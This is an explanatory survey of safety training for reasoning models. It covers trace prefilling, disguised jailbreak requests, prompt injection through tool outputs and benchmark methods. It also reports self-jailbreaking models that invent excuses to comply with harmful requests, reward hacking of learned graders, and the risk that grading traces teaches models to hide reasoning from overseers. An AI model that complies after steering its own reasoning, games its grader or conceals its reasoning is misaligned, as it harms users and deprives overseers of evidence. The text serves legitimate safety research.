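# Safety training for reasoning models, and why it can fail once the reasoning has been led astray

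## Reasoning models, safety training and reasoning led astray

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. The text of these steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, were among the first reasoning models. The steps help most in mathematics, programming and science, where a model can check its work and change course.

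Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary safety tests check whether they refuse when nothing has disturbed their reasoning. A model that passes may still fail to refuse once its reasoning trace has begun to work towards the harmful goal. This can happen because someone inserted text into the trace, because the model read something misleading, or because its own reasoning drifted there. The way a language model produces text helps explain why this failure is hard to train against.

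### Prompt, trace and answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let x be the prompt and y everything the model writes in reply. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, and Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, both split y into two parts, y = (r, a), where r is the reasoning trace and a is the final answer. The model draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it:

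P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Grouping the factors gives P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) × P(a | x, r). The answer a depends on both the prompt x and the trace r.

This formula does not depend on who wrote r. If someone places a passage r₀ at the start of the trace, the model samples from P(r₁, a | x, r₀), where r₁ is the rest of the trace, just as it would if it had written r₀ itself. Every later factor is conditioned on r₀, so a sentence near the beginning can shift everything that follows.

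A hypothetical model might open 2% of its reasoning traces with an unsafe line of reasoning, always follow it through to a harmful answer, and refuse in the other 98%. An ordinary safety test would give this model a score of 98% because it averages over the openings the model tends to write, but an adversary who can choose the opening would get a harmful answer every time.

Real models can come close to this. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that on some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning trace is enough to determine whether certain small models refuse. They also point out that a chat model without a trace has to commit to refusing or complying in the first words of its reply, while a reasoning model can in principle turn towards or away from refusal at any point in its trace.

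### How developers train these models

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and the outputs they want, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those outputs more probable. For each desired output y, training lowers −log P(y | x), which by the formula above is a sum over the tokens of y. The model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the desired tokens before it, so it isn't trained to continue from bad text unless developers include some in the data.

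In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled a group of 16 outputs for each question. An output's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. On mathematics, the reward checked whether the final answer was correct and the format was right, but did not score the reasoning steps. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

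Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A large share of the experiments on unsafe reasoning use students of DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues made six such students by fine-tuning smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. They did not use reinforcement learning on the students.

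Such students start out weakly aligned because of how they were trained. Five of the six began as base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse. DeepSeek-R1 had a reinforcement learning stage with a safety reward, for which DeepSeek labelled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no comparable training is on record for the students. They probably learned whatever refusals they produce by imitating the teacher.

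The sixth student, with 70 billion parameters, is more informative because it began as Llama 3.3, an assistant that already had safety training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this student with the original Llama 3.3. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad set of prompts drawn from regulations and company policies, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on a test of code interpreter misuse. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which covers the whole distilled series, also reports that distillation damaged safety. A method that greatly improves one of these students may therefore be adding safety that a commercial model already has, so its gains might not carry over to commercial models.

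### Where the unsafe reasoning comes from

Studies differ in how much of the text an adversary controls, and their results are easy to confuse. In the simplest case, the adversary makes an openly harmful request and the model writes all of its reasoning, r. The request itself gives the model clear grounds to refuse, and most refusal training prepares it for this case.

In a disguised request, or jailbreak, the adversary still controls only x but hides the request's purpose, for instance behind a hypothetical scenario. The model writes the whole trace, starting from a misleading premise. When Guo and colleagues combined harmful questions with templates of this kind, the unsafe share of responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 9.0% to 12.1% for o1. The o1 figures include whatever filters OpenAI runs around the model, while the DeepSeek-R1 figures are for the bare model. With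 DeepSeek's own filter on, the unsafe share under attack was 4.3%.

The adversary can also alter the trace directly. The request may then be undisguised, because the injected reasoning steers the model. Ordinary chat users lack the access this requires. But anyone who runs a model with open weights controls the text it continues from, and Peng and colleagues note that some commercial interfaces let a developer begin the model's reply. The adversary may write only the opening of the trace, which leaves the model room to change course, or replace the whole trace, so that the model can recover only in the final answer.

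Unsafe reasoning can also enter through earlier turns of a conversation or through the output of a tool, such as a web page the model has fetched. In the notation, this text is part of x. The adversary needs no special access and only has to put the text somewhere the model will read it. Zhou and colleagues call this prompt injection when the planted text contains instructions meant to override the developer's. Text in x sits outside the markers that enclose the trace, so a model could in principle learn to distrust it because of its position, but the model has no such cue for text inside the trace. A defence that works for text outside the trace therefore needs a separate test for text inside it, and vice versa.

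Reasoning can be led astray without an adversary, as Yong and Bach (2025) show in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They gave openly harmful requests to models that had been trained further on harmless mathematics or programming problems. Before this reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but afterwards they did so 60–95% of the time. In many of these failures, the model made up an excuse in its trace that the user had never offered, such as a legitimate professional purpose. The models usually recognised that the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of the cases with such an excuse, the model had also stated in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal, and when asked to classify the prompts, the same models labelled them as unsafe with 95–99% accuracy.

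### Scores and judges

Researchers often measure safety with the safety score, the percentage of harmful prompts that get a safe response, or the attack success rate, the percentage that get an unsafe one. The two add up to 100% when they are calculated with the same prompts, the same judge and one response per prompt. Researchers such as Yong and Bach report an attack success rate even when there is no attack. Neither measure penalises a model that refuses everything, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

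Human labelling is slow, so most studies use an automated judge to decide which responses are safe. The judge may be a search for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose, or a general language model with written instructions. The choice of judge can change the results by more than the effect under study. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96.0% success rate for one family of disguised requests with phrase matching, but 2.7% with a language model as judge. When they read the final responses of one target model, 31 of 50 only restated the request in English, with no refusal phrase and no help.

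Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and their own judge by 0.01. That judge uses the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings, originally from 1 to 5, are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rambling non-refusal thus scores about as low as a refusal. Reasoning models bring further trouble because their outputs are so long. On 272 labelled outputs from such models, Jiang and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with people 70.2% of the time and the best of four judges, the classifier Llama-Guard, 88.2%. That still leaves roughly one verdict in eight wrong, which is a lot when two training methods differ by a few points.

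Safety scores also depend on which part of the output the judge reads. When Jiang and colleagues judged traces and answers separately for DeepSeek-R1 and its students, 63.5% of the answers were safe, but only 41.1% of the outputs were safe in both parts. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, without the company's filter, had a safety score of 58.0% on one test with the trace hidden and 35.0% with it shown. A low score can therefore mean that the answer was harmful, or that the model refused properly after revealing something harmful in the trace.

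More attempts also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. Reasoning models show the effect after only a few attempts. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses from DeepSeek-R1 to each of 60 harmful prompts. They judged 93.7% of the responses safe, but all five were safe for only 78.3% of the prompts.

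### The main tests

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT from 313 openly harmful prompts in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. They chose questions that leading models of the time refused, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The benchmark therefore tests a model's willingness to help more than its dangerous knowledge. Many later studies use the prompts with their own judge, so their StrongREJECT scores may not be comparable. For example, Jiang and colleagues report a score of 42.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, judging the reasoning trace and answer together. Peng and colleagues report 67.75% for the same model, using a different judge and judging only the answer.

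*HarmBench* (2024) aimed to standardise comparisons between attacks and defences, and its first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), it sorts harmful behaviours into standard, contextual, copyright and multimodal groups and includes its own trained classifier. The copyright group can make the results misleading. Guo and colleagues attribute much of DeepSeek-R1's poor performance on HarmBench to requests for things like song lyrics, which have little to do with violence or weapons.

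WildJailbreak tests models on disguised requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) built the dataset by collecting tactics from real conversations and having language models write new prompts with them, for a total of 262,000 examples. Because the dataset is used for both training and testing, it is worth checking whether a high-scoring model was trained on similar prompts. The number of test prompts also varies between papers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses 2,000, and *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses 250.

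FORTRESS is smaller and more specialised. Experts wrote its 500 adversarial prompts, which cover chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, political violence, and criminal and financial activity. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), each prompt has a harmless counterpart that a model should answer, and a language model grades every response against about seven yes-or-no criteria written for that prompt. FORTRESS reports an average risk score, which some papers subtract from 100 so that higher means safer, and a separate score for over-refusal.

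The usual test for over-refusal alone is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Zhou and colleagues found that o3-mini, the safest model in their comparison, also refused the largest share of the safe prompts, 7.2%. The Llama 3.3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

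### Percentages and percentage points

Papers in this field report some changes in percentage points and others as relative percentages. A fall in a safety score from 67.75% to 47.59% is a drop of 20.2 percentage points, or a relative drop of 29.8%. Stated as an attack success rate, the same result is a rise from 32.25% to 52.41%, which is also 20.2 points but a relative increase of 63%.

Peng and colleagues report that safety fell by 36.4% when models had to continue from an unsafe model's reasoning and rose by 91.7% when they continued from a safer model's. In points, the average changes were similar, with a fall of 21.3 and a rise of 19.9. Most of the gap between the two percentages comes from one model that rose from 14.01% to 51.12%, because a low starting score makes the relative change larger.

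Some papers make the opposite mistake and report a difference in percentage points as a percentage. Nguyen and colleagues write the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% as "93.3%". Guo and colleagues describe a "33.8% decrease" in safe responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet under jailbreaks, but in their table the share falls from 85.7% to 51.9%, a drop of 33.8 points, or 39% in relative terms.

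## The case for training on the final answer: refusals, preferences and rewards

Users act on a model's final answer, so the simplest way to make a reasoning model safer is to judge only its answers, not its reasoning trace. Developers had already built refusal training and preference tuning for chat models, which had no trace to judge, and both methods carry over to reasoning models with few changes.

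### Why judge only the answer?

Answers take less work to grade than reasoning traces. The model described in *DeepSeek-R1* wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024, and a grader of answers can skip all of that reasoning. The grading criterion is also clearer for answers, because an answer either gives someone meaningful help in doing harm or doesn't, while a trace may mention a dangerous method only to reject it. The same grader can score any model's answers, however that model reasons, and nobody has to write examples of good reasoning first.

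When DeepSeek's team tried rewarding individual steps on reasoning tasks instead of the final answer, they found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was right. They also concluded that training a model to grade the steps leads to reward hacking, in which the model being graded learns to score well without doing what the developers wanted.

Another argument for grading only the answer is that it removes the direct incentive to make the trace look good at the expense of honesty. If a grader marks down traces that contain harmful reasoning, the model can raise its score by reasoning differently, or by reasoning much as before and writing less of it down. The grader can't easily tell which has happened, and in the second case people who read traces to catch misbehaviour lose evidence. Grading only the answer still puts some indirect pressure on the trace, because training on the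 answer also changes the trace that led to it.

Training on the final answer works best when the developer hides the reasoning trace. People who run an open-weight model can read everything it writes, and Zhou and colleagues found that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and related models was a greater safety concern than their final answers. A grader that sees only the final answer would miss harmful content in the trace.

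### Refusal training

Refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. For a reasoning model, they can leave the reasoning trace r out of the loss, which becomes −log P(a | x, r), where x is the request and a is the refusal. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.99 the loss is 0.01, so there is little left to learn from that example.

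Refusal training works well on openly harmful requests. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that it is brittle on other requests because it teaches a model more about when to refuse than about what a harmful answer contains. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive of harm. In the published parts of the reasoning trace for the request it answered, o3 treated it as a calculation and never mentioned safety.

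*ALTSTEER* (2026) likewise describes safety centred on refusals as shallow and brittle. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work on chat models that gives "shallow" a more exact meaning, namely that safety training mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of the reply.

OpenAI responded by continuing to judge the output, but more finely. In the reinforcement learning stage of what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training, one model scores the answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, h × s. Both scoring models are given only the prompt and the final answer. For example, a full set of harmful instructions with h = 0.9 and s = 0 would get a reward of 0, and a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would get 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative might get 0.6. The reward therefore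 favors the most helpful answer that stays within the rules.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and sampled four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe when these involved illicit behaviour. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate comparison, human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

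This is good evidence that a reward on the answer can teach a model more than when to refuse. It is weaker evidence about answer-only training, because an earlier fine-tuning stage trained the models on reasoning traces about OpenAI's written policies. The models also wrote their own traces throughout the comparison, so it doesn't show how they would behave if someone else had started the reasoning.

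### Preference tuning

Refusal training shows the model one good output per prompt. Preference tuning shows it two and trains it to favour the better one. The traditional method first trains a separate reward model on people's choices, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. For one pair of outputs, their loss is

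loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) ] ).

In this formula:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one.
- P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before preference tuning, called the reference model.
- β is a positive number that sets how closely the new model has to stay to the reference model. A larger β holds it closer.
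- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Training lowers this loss, averaged over all the pairs. Each log-ratio, log(P / P₀), is positive if tuning has made the output more probable and negative if it has made it less probable.

The formula follows from the older method. Suppose a reward function R(x, y) scores every output, and developers want the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β times its divergence from the reference model. The best possible model has

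P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(x, y) = β log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). A standard model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that a person prefers y⁺ at σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)). The term with Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains is the expression inside the logarithm of the loss, and nobody has to calculate Z(x), which would mean summing over every possible output.

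In an example with β = 0.1, y⁺ is a refusal of a harmful request and y⁻ is a harmful answer. After some tuning, the refusal has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the harmful answer has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. Before tuning, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was log 2 ≈ 0.69. The weight on the pair's gradient, which is proportional to σ(−margin), has also fallen, with σ(−margin) going from 0.50 to 0.38. This weight is largest for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

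The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss, though the refusal is 37% as probable as it was. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more likely to refuse. Some of the probability may have moved to outputs outside the pair.

For a reasoning model, y contains both the trace and the answer, and the log-ratio of the whole output is the trace's log-ratio plus the answer's. Training on whole outputs therefore changes the traces too, even if people compared only the answers. When the rejected output contains unsafe reasoning, the loss makes both that reasoning and the harmful text after it less probable, but it gives the model no example of a better way to continue from the same point.

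Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It performed as well as or better than reinforcement learning and needed no new samples during training. That simplicity made it attractive, but these experiments predate reasoning models and provide little evidence about their safety.

### Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward

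Preference tuning, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, uses a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new outputs, so the training data changes as the model does. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, calculates the advantage defined earlier by comparing each output's reward with the average for its group.

Suppose the safety reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and 15 outputs out of 16 are safe. The mean reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. Each safe output has an advantage of (1 − 0.9375) / 0.242 ≈ 0.26. The unsafe one has an advantage of about −3.9, so training strongly discourages it. If all 16 are safe, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the prompt about which answers are safer.

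GRPO also limits how much one update can gain from changing an output's probability. Let ρ be the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, A its advantage and ε a chosen limit. The training algorithm maximises the average of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With a positive advantage, raising ρ beyond 1 + ε brings no further gain. A separate penalty keeps the model near a reference model, as β does in preference tuning.

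Peng and colleagues use a variant called DAPO, for decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization. "Decoupled clip" means that the upper and lower limits can differ, so a developer can let the probability of unlikely tokens rise further. "Dynamic sampling" means that the algorithm discards a prompt when all its outputs score zero or all score above a threshold, which saves computation on prompts that would contribute almost nothing. In their version, the algorithm applies the ratio and the limits to each token and averages over all the tokens in the group.

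An outcome reward is based only on the final answer, but training applies the same advantage to every token in the output. If the answer is safe, the whole reasoning trace that led to it becomes more probable, including any poor reasoning. Most of the tokens that training adjusts may belong to this trace.

### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek's own safety training only partly follows the answer-only approach. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it took place in the second and final stage of reinforcement learning, which lasted 1,700 steps. Rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic carried over from earlier training, but the team added general instructions and learned reward models only in the last 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes this order to the fragility of early reasoning skills, which earlier stages had to consolidate before learned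 rewards became feasible.

The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. The safety reward was based on both the trace and the summary, and came from a model trained on single labelled responses rather than pairs. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and received only the matching reward. A response to a safety prompt therefore got no explicit credit for also being useful, as it would under OpenAI's product h × s.

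DeepSeek kept the stage short because longer training against learned rewards risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming contests fell. This complicates the case for answer-only training, because answers can be hard to grade too. No test can check whether a reply is helpful or harmless the way tests check code, and a model can exploit the flaws in a learned grader.

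It is unclear how much safety those 400 steps added, because DeepSeek's table of results for each stage covers knowledge, programming, mathematics and following instructions but has no safety test.

### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, December 2025) gives a better view of what reinforcement learning adds, because it compares it with other training methods. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, which has a different architecture from the other two. For supervised fine-tuning, they used three sets of safe reasoning examples: SafeChain, R2D-R1 and STAR-1, which has about 1,000 examples. They also used the R2D-R1 data for contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), a form of preference tuning. For reinforcement learning, they had the model write its own responses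 to the STAR-1 prompts and scored them with an existing reward model.

The study used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and its results support reinforcement learning over fine-tuning. But because the reward covered the trace and the answer together, the study can't show that a reward on the answer alone would do as well.

The table gives the main results for two of the models. On AttaQ, a reward model scores harmlessness from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 kinds of risk, as judged by GPT-4o. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science and AIME24 tests competition mathematics, both scored as percentages. Higher scores are better throughout.

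| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.24 | 46.30 |
| + fine-tuning on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.48 | 42.60 |
| + fine-tuning on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.53 | 39.64 |
| + fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.54 | 46.88 |
| + CPO | 0.59 | 0.41 | 47.85 | 41.67 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.68 | 49.53 |
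| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.53 | 74.22 |
| + fine-tuning on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.01 | 67.60 |
| + fine-tuning on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.83 | 60.05 |
| + fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.79 | 74.69 |
| + CPO | 0.79 | 0.55 | 53.54 | 68.33 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.33 | 75.16 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores on both models and mostly preserved their reasoning, apart from a small drop on GPQA-Diamond for Qwen3-8B. But it beat the best fine-tuning by only 0.02 and 0.03 on AttaQ, and by 0.07 on AIR-Bench for both models. The choice of fine-tuning data made a much larger difference. STAR-1 made both models safer, while SafeChain did not improve the student's safety and made Qwen3-8B markedly less safe. The gains in mathematics are hard to interpret because AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the student's lead of 2.65 points over fine-tuning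 on STAR-1 amounts to less than one problem.

The Granite results show a clearer weakness of fine-tuning. STAR-1 raised the student's average AttaQ score by 0.39 but Granite's by only 0.02. Granite had less room to improve because it started from a higher score, but the student still overtook it. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits the student because both derive from DeepSeek-R1, and they found that the student assigned the STAR-1 texts higher probabilities. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because each model learns from text in its own style.

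Jia and colleagues also studied moments of reflection, marked by words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". They took passages containing these words from the untrained student's traces and made each version of the student follow the same text. At every reflection word they measured entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability and higher when several tokens are plausible.

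On harmful prompts, average entropy fell from 0.24 bits in the original student to 0.12 after fine-tuning and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On AIME24, a mathematics benchmark, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after fine-tuning and was 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration but still lets the model explore in mathematics.

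The measurements can be interpreted in other ways. Low entropy means that a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words, which it could also do while reasoning towards a harmful answer. The explanation for mathematics doesn't fit the scores well either. Jia and colleagues link the fine-tuned model's lower entropy to worse reasoning, but that model scored slightly higher on AIME24 than the original.

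The entropy experiment came close to testing recovery, but it measured only the trained models' uncertainty as they followed another model's reasoning on harmful prompts. The models did not continue from that reasoning to answers that could be judged. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation lacks targeted adversarial attacks and red-team prompts, and that they tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

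### The suspected weakness

Reinforcement learning may leave a gap because it trains a model on traces the model writes itself. If a model opens 2% of its traces unsafely, a group of 16 outputs has a 28% chance of containing at least one such opening. Once training has brought the rate down to 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. Most groups then contain only safe outputs, so the advantages are zero and DAPO would discard the prompt. As the model gets better at starting well, it therefore gets less practice at continuing from a bad start.

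Large training runs don't necessarily solve this. If DeepSeek kept the first stage's batch size of 512 outputs, the last 400 steps of its second stage produced about 205,000 outputs. An opening with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have appeared about twice, even if every prompt had been harmful.

The few examples that do occur may also train the wrong behaviour. If an output starts badly and ends in a harmful answer, its negative advantage applies to every token, and the model can improve just by avoiding that start. If it ends in a refusal instead, the reward reinforces the bad start as much as the recovery.

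The argument isn't conclusive, because models generalise. All of a model's outputs come from the same weights, so a habit of checking whether a request is harmful might work at any point in a trace, including points that training never reached. Results in mathematics are somewhat encouraging. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a version of the model trained only with rule-based rewards on answers and format used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often by the end of training, though it was never rewarded for reflecting. But that model solved only 15.6% of its AIME problems at the start, so it had far more mistakes to learn from than a model that can earn full reward by refusing in its first few lines.

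Peng and colleagues make a similar argument, and report that models trained with DAPO become less safe when they continue from another model's unsafe reasoning. This fits the argument, but it would also happen if models tend to follow whatever text comes before, however common such text was in their training. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same prompts, outcome reward and number of generated tokens, but start some of one copy's traces with unsafe reasoning. If that copy recovered much more often from unsafe openings that were not in its training, while both copies scored alike on ordinary harmful prompts, lack of practice would be the likely cause. If both recovered equally well, the argument would be wrong.

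Researchers could also record how often a model reaches each kind of unsafe reasoning during ordinary training and compare this with how often it later recovers from that kind. The argument predicts better recovery from the kinds it reached more often. As a control, researchers would need to inject harmless text by the same outside author, since a model might do worse after any passage in an unfamiliar style.

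## The case for teaching safe reasoning through written rules and worked examples

A model trained only on final answers learns which answers developers want, but it has to work out for itself the rule that separates a request it should refuse from a similar one it should answer. Developers can instead write down their rules, collect reasoning traces that apply them to particular requests, and train the model to write similar traces.

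### How OpenAI's method works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the best-known version of this idea, which the company used for its o-series of reasoning models, beginning with o1. OpenAI gave two reasons why earlier models complied with some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. The models had to respond instantly, without thinking through borderline cases, and they had to infer the rules from labelled examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests poorly defined. Even in Constitutional AI, an earlier method built on written principles, the principles were used only to produce training labels and were never shown to the model being trained.

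The method has five steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give this model prompts sorted by safety category, and put the rules for the category in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. The model writes a trace that refers to the rules, then an answer.
3. A judge model that also has the rules scores these outputs, and the developers discard the poor ones.
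4. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left: the user's prompt, the trace and the answer.
5. They apply reinforcement learning, with the same judge supplying the reward.

Nobody has to write or label a trace or an answer by hand.

Deleting the rules in the fourth step is what makes the model learn them. Let S be the rules for a prompt x. The model from the first step, P₀, writes outputs with probability P₀(r, a | S, x), and the judge accepts some of them. Let Q(r, a | x) be the distribution of the accepted outputs. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log P(r, a | x) over Q, which is equal to

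H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which training can't change. KL(Q ‖ P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model in training, P, is from Q. It is zero only when P and Q match. The model therefore learns to write without the rules what it would have written with them, except for anything the judge rejected. Researchers call this context distillation.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that leaving a full set of policies in the prompt would make every prompt long and slow to process, and that the model might still miss the relevant instruction.

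The method may share the suspected weakness of reinforcement learning on answers. The traces in Q come from a model that was given the rules, and the judge removed the bad ones, so the student also gets little practice at continuing from reasoning that has gone wrong.

### The 2024 results and the method in 2026

In December 2024, OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. o1 refused more of the malicious requests in jailbreak prompts based on StrongREJECT, and fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest. OpenAI also reported that the training generalised well to safety scenarios unlike those it had covered. All these models are now long out of date. The comparison was also loose, because o1 differed from the others in much more than its safety training.

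OpenAI published one trace to illustrate the method. A user encoded a request for help keeping payments hidden from the police and told o1 not to reveal the decoded text. In the trace, o1 decoded the message, identified the encoding as an attempt to get around the policy, worked through the relevant rules and refused.

In one counterexample, o3, another o-series model, answered the pyrotechnics request in full, and the published parts of its trace don't mention safety. A model can apply a memorised rule only if something in the request leads it to recall that rule, and a request that reads like an engineering exercise may not do that.

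Pathmanathan and Huang report that developers of recent frontier models have since adopted the method and that other researchers have adapted it to smaller models. OpenAI itself kept a stage of fine-tuning on traces about its policies when it moved to safe-completion training in 2025.

Research in 2026 has mostly tried to improve the method. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) starts from deliberative alignment with a separate code of rules for each hazard category, and adds worked examples to help interpret the rules, much as courts use precedents to interpret statutes.

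*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticises fine-tuning for giving equal importance to the rules and the analysis that follows them. The fine-tuning loss is a sum over tokens, so if a trace had 300 tokens restating a rule and 100 applying it, three quarters of the terms would come from the restatement. A student model could then reduce most of its loss by learning to recite the rule.

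### Four public datasets

OpenAI's training data is proprietary, so academic researchers built their own datasets. SafeChain, STAR-1, RealSafe-R1 and UnsafeChain each pair prompts with safe reasoning traces and answers. The researchers used them only for supervised fine-tuning and skipped the reinforcement learning stage. Nearly all the models they trained were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Only STAR-1 follows OpenAI in giving the teacher model detailed written policies.

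To make SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote five responses to each, without being given any safety rules. The researchers kept an instruction only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, of which 17,888 have harmful instructions.

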